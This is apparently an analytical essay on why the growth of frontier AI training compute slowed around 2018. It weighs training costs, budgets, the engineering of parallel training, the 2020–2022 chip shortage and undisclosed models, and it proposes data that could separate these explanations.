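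But the estimates use very different prices. The price per operation is 15 times lower for GPT-3 than for AlphaGo Zero. Yet Lohn and Musser found that cloud GPU prices had been flat since at least 2017, although less precise number formats had made training two to three times faster. The blog post behind the $35 million figure used Google's public rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour. The figure estimates what an outsider would pay to repeat the experiment, and the post says Google's own cost was probably lower.

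Two estimates of the hardware's purchase price differ widely, but both imply that DeepMind's actual cost was a small fraction of $35 million. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs of the time had cost less than $10 million to buy, so $35 million would have been at least 3.5 times the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's early TPUs cost about $5,000 per chip, which comes to roughly $60 million for the 5,700 chips the 40-day experiment needed, once servers and networking are included. By their method, such a cluster loses only $1–2 million of its value in 40 days.

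At the same price per unit of compute, GPT-3 cost about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero because it used about twice as much compute. The claim that language models cost more therefore holds for this pair, but the increase was too small to explain a halt. Sevilla and colleagues mention that OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, enough for over 100 runs at GPT-3's estimated cost. OpenAI also needed those credits for other work, but they did not tightly limit a single run.

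Spending may still have been limited, because a company might pay for one famous demonstration without being willing to spend more on the next project. Sevilla and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted a lot of media attention, which may have justified their cost, while OpenAI could hope to recover GPT-3's cost from customers. If DeepMind treated Go as a unique milestone, its budget for that project is weak evidence of what companies would normally spend in 2018 or 2019.

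Later cost data don't show a spending ceiling either. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs kept rising 2.4x per year. Under a fixed ceiling, spending would have leveled off, and compute would have grown only as fast as the price of compute fell.

The data are more compatible with budgets that kept growing, but more slowly than before. If a dollar bought 1.4 to 1.75 times as much compute each year throughout, compute growth of 6x/year before 2018 required spending to grow 3.4x to 4.3x/year, compared with the 2.4x/year measured later. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that costs grew about 3.2x/year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, though that sample includes models of all sizes. Slower spending growth could itself have a technical cause, because companies would also have spent less if engineers could not make larger clusters work.

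Lohn attributes the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. By his estimate, increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raises a model's success rate on a set of programming problems from 64% to 74%, and a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. Larger models also cost more to run, and he calculates that a model that costs 100 times more to train costs about ten times more to run.

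Diminishing returns alone don't explain a break in 2018. Lohn's estimates use a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute has the same proportional effect at every scale, so returns were already diminishing when compute was growing fastest. They could have slowed growth only once the next step became expensive for the companies involved, and a few million dollars was not much for Google. Running costs also mattered little in 2018, because most of the largest models were research projects with few users. Diminishing returns and running costs could both matter much more for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

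### Splitting a model across many chips

A company with thousands of chips may not be able to train one model efficiently on all of them. The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a complete copy of the model, works on different examples, and then combines its updates with those of the other chips. OpenAI reported that adding chips this way brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016, which limited the value of larger runs.

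Around 2016 and 2017, several methods raised this limit. Training on larger batches gave each chip more work between updates. In Neural Architecture Search, Google trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs, so no single network had to run on all the chips. AlphaGo Zero's games were also independent, so machines in different places could play them with little communication. This helps explain why the largest runs of 2017 were of these kinds.

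Large language models raised a harder problem. According to Lohn, models with many more than a billion parameters often do not fit on a single GPU. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Developers then had to split the network itself across chips. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter language model from 2021, filled 280 GPUs, with the layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split among eight GPUs. These GPUs had to keep passing intermediate results to each other, and any that were waiting for data sat idle.

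Systems for training large models need specialist engineers, and mistakes are expensive. While preparing GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. OpenAI found the mistake only after training and decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

If this difficulty caused the slowdown, growth should have slowed most for single large models and picked up once engineers had better tools. The record for training compute roughly followed this pattern in Epoch AI's table, stalling for three years and then rising 36-fold in the eight months to GPT-3, soon after Nvidia researchers published a method for splitting language models of several billion parameters. But the largest language models probably did not need to be split until 2019 or later, and Epoch AI's best estimate for the start of the slowdown is January 2018. The difficulty of splitting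 models can therefore explain the later part of the stall better than its beginning. The earlier limits on data parallelism may have mattered more at the start, though OpenAI thought in 2018 that engineers had largely overcome them for some applications.

The difficulty of parallel training may also have made 10²² FLOP hard to exceed, since renting a thousand GPUs took little time or money, but few teams had the skills to train one network on them. If so, the overhang and this difficulty are two parts of one explanation.

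### The chip shortage and undisclosed models

Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the global chip shortage of 2020–2022 slowed the growth of the largest models. People working from home bought more electronics, while severe weather and trade disputes reduced supply. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price, and Nvidia struggled to supply enough A100s. One analyst reported that customers who had once found GPUs idle now had to queue for them.

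The chip shortage came too late to cause a break around 2018. Epoch AI's interval for the date of that break, excluding the two AlphaGo programs, ends in August 2019. The shortage could have contributed to the slowdown among the largest language models, since the interval for that break runs from April 2019 to December 2021. It could also help explain why the record for training compute rose only a fifth in the 14 months after GPT-3. But the record then jumped more than fivefold in September 2021, while chips were still scarce, so at least one large company could get the chips it needed. A temporary shortage should have led to unusually fast growth once supply recovered, but Epoch AI's growth estimate for the period since February 2022 is too imprecise to show whether that happened.

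If companies have trained large models in secret, the slowdown is smaller than it appears. Sevilla and colleagues point out that companies train most of the largest models and may not publish their results. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that other companies might already be using models trained on the scale of AlphaGo Zero in their products. Leaving out details about a published model has a similar effect. Nvidia and Microsoft described the hardware they used to train Megatron-Turing, but not how long they used it, so Lohn and Musser could not calculate the model's training compute.

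A few undisclosed training runs could easily explain a flat record in 2018 and 2019, but explaining a six-year slowdown this way would require much more secrecy. If frontier compute had grown 6x/year from January 2018 to May 2024 instead of 4.2x/year, the largest models would have used almost ten times as much compute by the end of that period as the known trend implies. The largest models trained around the time of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra would have used about as much compute as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, which came out one and a half to two years later. Several companies would have had to train such models without releasing them or letting anyone notice the clusters. Secrecy is a more serious problem for measuring growth since 2025, because developers have disclosed much less.

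### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Developers could have used up the easily available chips just as the engineering became harder, and budgets would then have grown more slowly. The shift from games to language could also have kept the record flat for longer. On the present evidence, the end of the overhang and the difficulty of parallel training best explain the lasting slowdown, while the time language models took to catch up best explains the pause after AlphaGo Zero. A spending ceiling in 2018 is much less likely.

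Separate trends for each field would help test these explanations. If the catch-up was the main cause, the largest image models should show no break in 2018, because they were not replacing game-playing systems at the frontier. If developers everywhere had run out of easy ways to add chips, image models should have slowed when they reached similar cluster sizes. Sevilla and colleagues had only 25 vision models from 2009 to 2022, too few to reliably estimate a break in the trend for the largest ones, but Epoch AI's database is now much bigger.

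Records of how many chips each developer owned would help to test the overhang explanation. If it is right, the share of those chips used in the largest run should have risen quickly until about 2018 and more slowly afterwards. If the share stayed small, unused chips remained available, and engineering difficulty or reluctance to spend would be a better explanation. Utilisation could help to distinguish between these two, because trouble with parallel training should have left chips idle in the larger clusters of 2018 and 2019, while a company that refused to pay for more chips could have kept its existing ones busy.

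Comparable cost estimates from before 2016 would show whether spending growth slowed when compute growth did. Cottier and colleagues' data begin in October 2015, little more than two years before the likely break, so they include too few early models for a comparison. Internal budget requests would be even more informative, because they could show whether managers turned down larger training runs or researchers never proposed them.
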